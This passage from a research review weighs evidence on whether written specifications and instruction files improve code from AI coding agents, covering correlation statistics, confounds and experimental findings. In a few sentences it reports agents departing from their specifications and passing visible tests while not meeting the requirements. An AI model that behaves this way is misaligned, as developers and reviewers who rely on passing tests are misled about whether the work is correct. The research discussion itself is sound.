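Cliff's δ compares the two groups. For complexity, a δ of −0.42 means that a randomly chosen high-scoring repository has less complex code than a low-scoring one about 71% of the time. Spearman's ρ measures how closely two rankings agree across all the repositories. A ρ of −0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in rank.

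The correlations are weak. Neither the difference in bugs between the two groups nor the correlation for vulnerabilities is statistically significant. The correlation for bugs is significant only because the team used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual limit of 0.05. Repositories with middling specifications had the most vulnerabilities, at 0.274 per 1,000 lines.

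Even firm correlations wouldn't show that better specifications cause better code. The high-scoring projects had about four times as many contributors, and a larger team may both write better documents and review its code more carefully. Claudino and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The study counted an automatic analyser's warnings as bugs and vulnerabilities, and the analyser examined each whole repository, including any code that wasn't written from a specification. The share of bug fixes depends on how developers word their commit messages. The study also didn't measure whether the code did what its specification required, so it doesn't show whether the documents constrained the agents.

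### Practitioners' reports and controlled findings

Practitioner reports and experiments both show that written designs influence what agents build. Canedo's comparison of formats found this for a single system, and Ghimire and Damian's repository data are consistent with it. Among 7,480 commits that changed code covered by an import rule, Ghimire and Damian confirmed only 14 that added a violation. Five of the 14 were among the 1,728 commits with visible signs of an agent and nine were among the other 5,752, which is too few to show a difference. Practitioner reports and experiments also show that agents depart from parts of what they are given, especially in long or complicated work.

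The evidence is less favourable on whether the code works better. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that instruction files didn't significantly improve agents' performance, although the agents followed them well and did more testing and exploration. In Dente and colleagues' experiments, agents kept the required structure but passed fewer tests as rules were added. InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* reports that having a specification didn't help reviewers find more bugs. It made them more confident in judging whether code had drifted, but they took longer to review it.

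These results don't necessarily contradict the practitioners' reports. A developer may call an agent reliable because it builds a feature the way the team wanted, which a benchmark that only runs tests doesn't measure. The reports are weaker evidence that the code is correct, since practitioners mostly judge correctness by agent-written tests, and agents in experiments often pass the tests they can see while departing from the specification.

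Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit may instead come from writing the specification. A developer who answers an agent's questions and corrects its draft works out what the program should do, and would then give better instructions even without the file. Most experiments can't detect this because the researchers have already decided what the agent should build. To test it, Agarwal and colleagues propose comparing three conditions on the same tasks: the developer writes a specification and gives it to the agent, writes one and withholds it, or writes none. If the first two produced equally good code, any improvement over the third would come from the developer's clearer thinking, and the document would add little control over the agent.
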